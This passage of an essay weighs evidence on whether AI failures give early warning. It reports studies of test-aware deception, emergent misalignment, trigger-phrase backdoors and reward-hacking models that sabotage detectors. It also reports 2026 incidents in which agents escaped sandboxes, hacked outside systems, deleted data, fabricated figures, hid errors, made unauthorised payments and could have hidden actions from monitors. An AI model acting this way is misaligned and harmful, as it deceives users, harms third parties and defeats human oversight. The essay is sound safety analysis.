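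The failures of released models are more informative. According to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post from July 2026, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update. This is close to what Dewey expected, because the failure was obvious, people could trace its cause, and OpenAI could reverse the change. But the post counts it as the first of at least three high-profile mistakes in OpenAI's alignment training, which suggests that the company did not learn a general lesson from it.

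In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's record of AI incidents. OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. Dewey's argument depends on people both noticing a warning and acting on it, and here the warning did not prevent the damage. The incident is a problem for his argument but gives little support to the treacherous turn, since nothing was hidden.

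Some failures may appear only after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) wrote for OpenAI that developers can learn only so much in a laboratory, and proposed having a reasoning model examine how users respond to find misbehaviour nobody had thought to test for. This would make early warnings more useful, but it depends on users reacting to the failure, so it would help least with false answers that look right.

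### Tests that a model can recognise

The strongest evidence against relying on tests comes from work published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) summarises their finding that advanced models can hide their goals and adapt to avoid detection during safety tests. The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models to consult written rules against such actions before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

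The researchers found the failure and apparently trained it away, but some of the improvement may have come from models recognising tests more often. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the situation was probably a test, and the researchers found that models behaved better when they recognised this. In one experimental training run, the rate of such awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

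Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises 2 per cent of the tests, it will misbehave in 9.8 per cent of all tests. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the measured rate falls to 7.9 per cent, although its behaviour in real use is unchanged. If it recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate is only 0.5 per cent.

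Recognising a test does not take much intelligence. Ngo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which simple digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluations and resume it afterwards.

This evidence favours the supporter over the critic, because anyone who relies on early warnings needs tests to stay informative. A supporter would conclude that tests become less reliable as models improve, and would add that the researchers could count only the awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning. A critic would conclude that the early-warning process is working, because researchers found the problem, measured it and can try to build more realistic tests. In 2025 the effect was still small enough for most of the tests to remain useful.

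Researchers have relied heavily on models' written reasoning to find such problems. When Anthropic's research agents cheated, their writing tended to show it. But in September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could reveal about potential misbehaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American policy institute CSIS, warns that future models may learn to leave things out of their reasoning or hide it. It adds that short tests can miss behaviour that develops only over long tasks or repeated conversations.

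This too favours the supporters, though less than it may seem to. OpenAI measured the decline, so it knew to trust the reasoning less. Reasoning can also become less revealing for harmless reasons, for instance because a more capable model needs to write down fewer steps. The decline would be much more worrying if researchers found it mainly in cases where the model misbehaved.

### Narrow training with broad effects

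Some researchers look for failures by causing them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. When asked a set of questions unrelated to code, the original model gave no harmful or hostile answers. The retrained model gave them about 20 per cent of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humanity.

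Betley and colleagues trained another copy on similar code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That copy did not become hostile, so the insecure code alone was not the cause. The hostile model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant secretly harming its user. In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

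Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic followed this up in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by studying a fault that could arise in normal development. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used rewards to train it on real tasks where it could cheat. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

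The researchers also found a surprisingly simple remedy. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable for the task, the model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because training no longer linked cheating with being a bad assistant.

Critics have a strong example here, because researchers found a dangerous effect that few people had expected, explained it reasonably well and reduced it by experiment, without a theory of ideal agents. But supporters can point to the model that passed in chat and failed as an agent, which is what they predict will happen when developers train a failure away. On balance, the studies show that experiments can teach general lessons about trained systems, which is the part of Dewey's argument that supporters most doubted. They also show that a developer who tested only the chat assistant would have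 missed the failure.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main model involved was an unreleased OpenAI research model.

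In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, and the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI then began publishing reports of misbehaviour, starting with six. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* describes a model that wrote notes to itself about hiding errors from its user and made up historical data to cover them. Another model invented the figures its user wanted when it could not find them.

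*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases by mid-October. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, even though the question of whether this was ethical had come up repeatedly in its written reasoning. In another, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. Most of the cases dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

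The delay between an incident and its discovery matters a great deal, because a warning is useful only if it comes while people can still act on it. The reports give dates for three of the cases:

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from someone else's wallet | 26 June | September |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July |
| A research model in training reached a public chatbot | 20 September | Within 15 minutes |

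The dates for Hugging Face come from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the September case, OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours after a monitoring system issued an alert. The company then paused training of its most capable models.

Detection appears to have become much faster, but recent cases that take months to discover cannot be on the list yet, so recent detection will look faster than it is. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI also warned that its reports describe individual instances and do not show how often models misbehave. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's attorney general alleged at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent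 Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem.

People also disagree about what caused the incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests overseen by an Israeli company, Irregular. Its chief executive blamed a mistake in setting up the tests and denied that the models had defeated the safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. If he is right, ordinary care would have kept those models off the internet. But the mistake explains only how they got out, not why some of them then attacked systems outside the test.

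Bengio's explanation, quoted by Forlini, is that automated graders had probably rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating successfully in earlier training, which would make them more likely to cheat later. OpenAI has since said that it improved its grading. But on 6 October one of the models it uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings, so the graders need checking too.

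MacDiarmid and colleagues published their results on rewarded cheating about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Bengio's explanation is correct, those results were an early warning. That would confirm Dewey's prediction that informative failures come early, but weaken the hope that developers will act on them in time.

A critic of the early programme would say that these were mostly experimental systems, that the damage was limited, and that people responded. By the end of October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and having teams of agents look for ways out. A supporter would answer that in several cases people noticed only after the agents had finished, and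 that a more capable system might leave nobody able to respond. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research also found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified this.

The incidents clearly count against the assumption that developers will notice a failure as it happens. They are weaker evidence for the treacherous turn, because the agents mostly seem to have been trying to finish their tasks, and none of the reports shows an AI that behaved well for a long time while waiting for a chance to act.

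OpenAI disclosed a case on 18 November that is harder to classify. Hindustan Times reported that an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thought the behaviour might come from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but it wasn't sure. If so, a safety measure had caused a new kind of misbehaviour. The institute had long warned about unforeseen faults like this, but people found this one before it did any harm.

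### A cancelled release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

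This is the best recent example of an early warning that worked. Developers tested a model, found a serious fault and gave up a commercially valuable release before users could come to harm. The case also differs from Bostrom's story, where the more capable AI does better in its tests. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found something similar with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. In these two cases at least, testers could still detect the more capable model's misbehaviour.

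According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further by reward. A supporter would point out that if the next version passes the same tests, it may have become more honest, or it may have learned which kinds of dishonesty the tests detect. Jain also said that making the model less "lazy" about difficult tasks, as OpenAI had done, involved a trade-off, because a more persistent model is harder to keep within its limits. Competition would push developers to build more persistent models.

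The decision modestly supports the critics. It shows that tests could still catch an important failure in one of the most capable models of 2026 and that a company would act on the result, but it can't show how many other failures the tests missed.

### Observations that would tell the two views apart

Researchers could measure whether people are getting better or worse at finding hidden faults. One team would train faults into some models, as Betley and colleagues did with their trigger phrase, and a second team would search for them without knowing which models had them. The teams would repeat this with each generation of models. If the second team found 18 of 20 faults in one generation and 9 of 20 in the next, after the same amount of work, that would be strong evidence for the supporters, because a drop at least that large would happen about one time in 350 if the team's ability had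 not changed. A steady or rising share over several generations would favour the critics. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, but the trend would still be informative.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside groups access to its models and internal records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether selected models, including some unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

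The number of undiscovered incidents also matters, and two independent searches of the same records could give a rough estimate of it. If one search finds 40 incidents and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, the second search has caught half of what the first one found. If it catches half of all incidents, there are about 60 in total. The two searches have found 50 of them, so about 10 are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both searches to find, and those incidents would worry Bostrom most. The searches should therefore use different methods. For example, one could examine the models' reasoning and the other only their actions.

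OpenAI could gather more evidence from the repaired version of GPT-6.1 Astra by having outside researchers write new tests for it after training had finished, in realistic settings the developers had never used. If the model and its successors stayed honest in those settings, that would support the view that people can correct failures as they appear. If the model passed the old tests but did badly on the new ones, that would be the behaviour Ngo and colleagues warned about.
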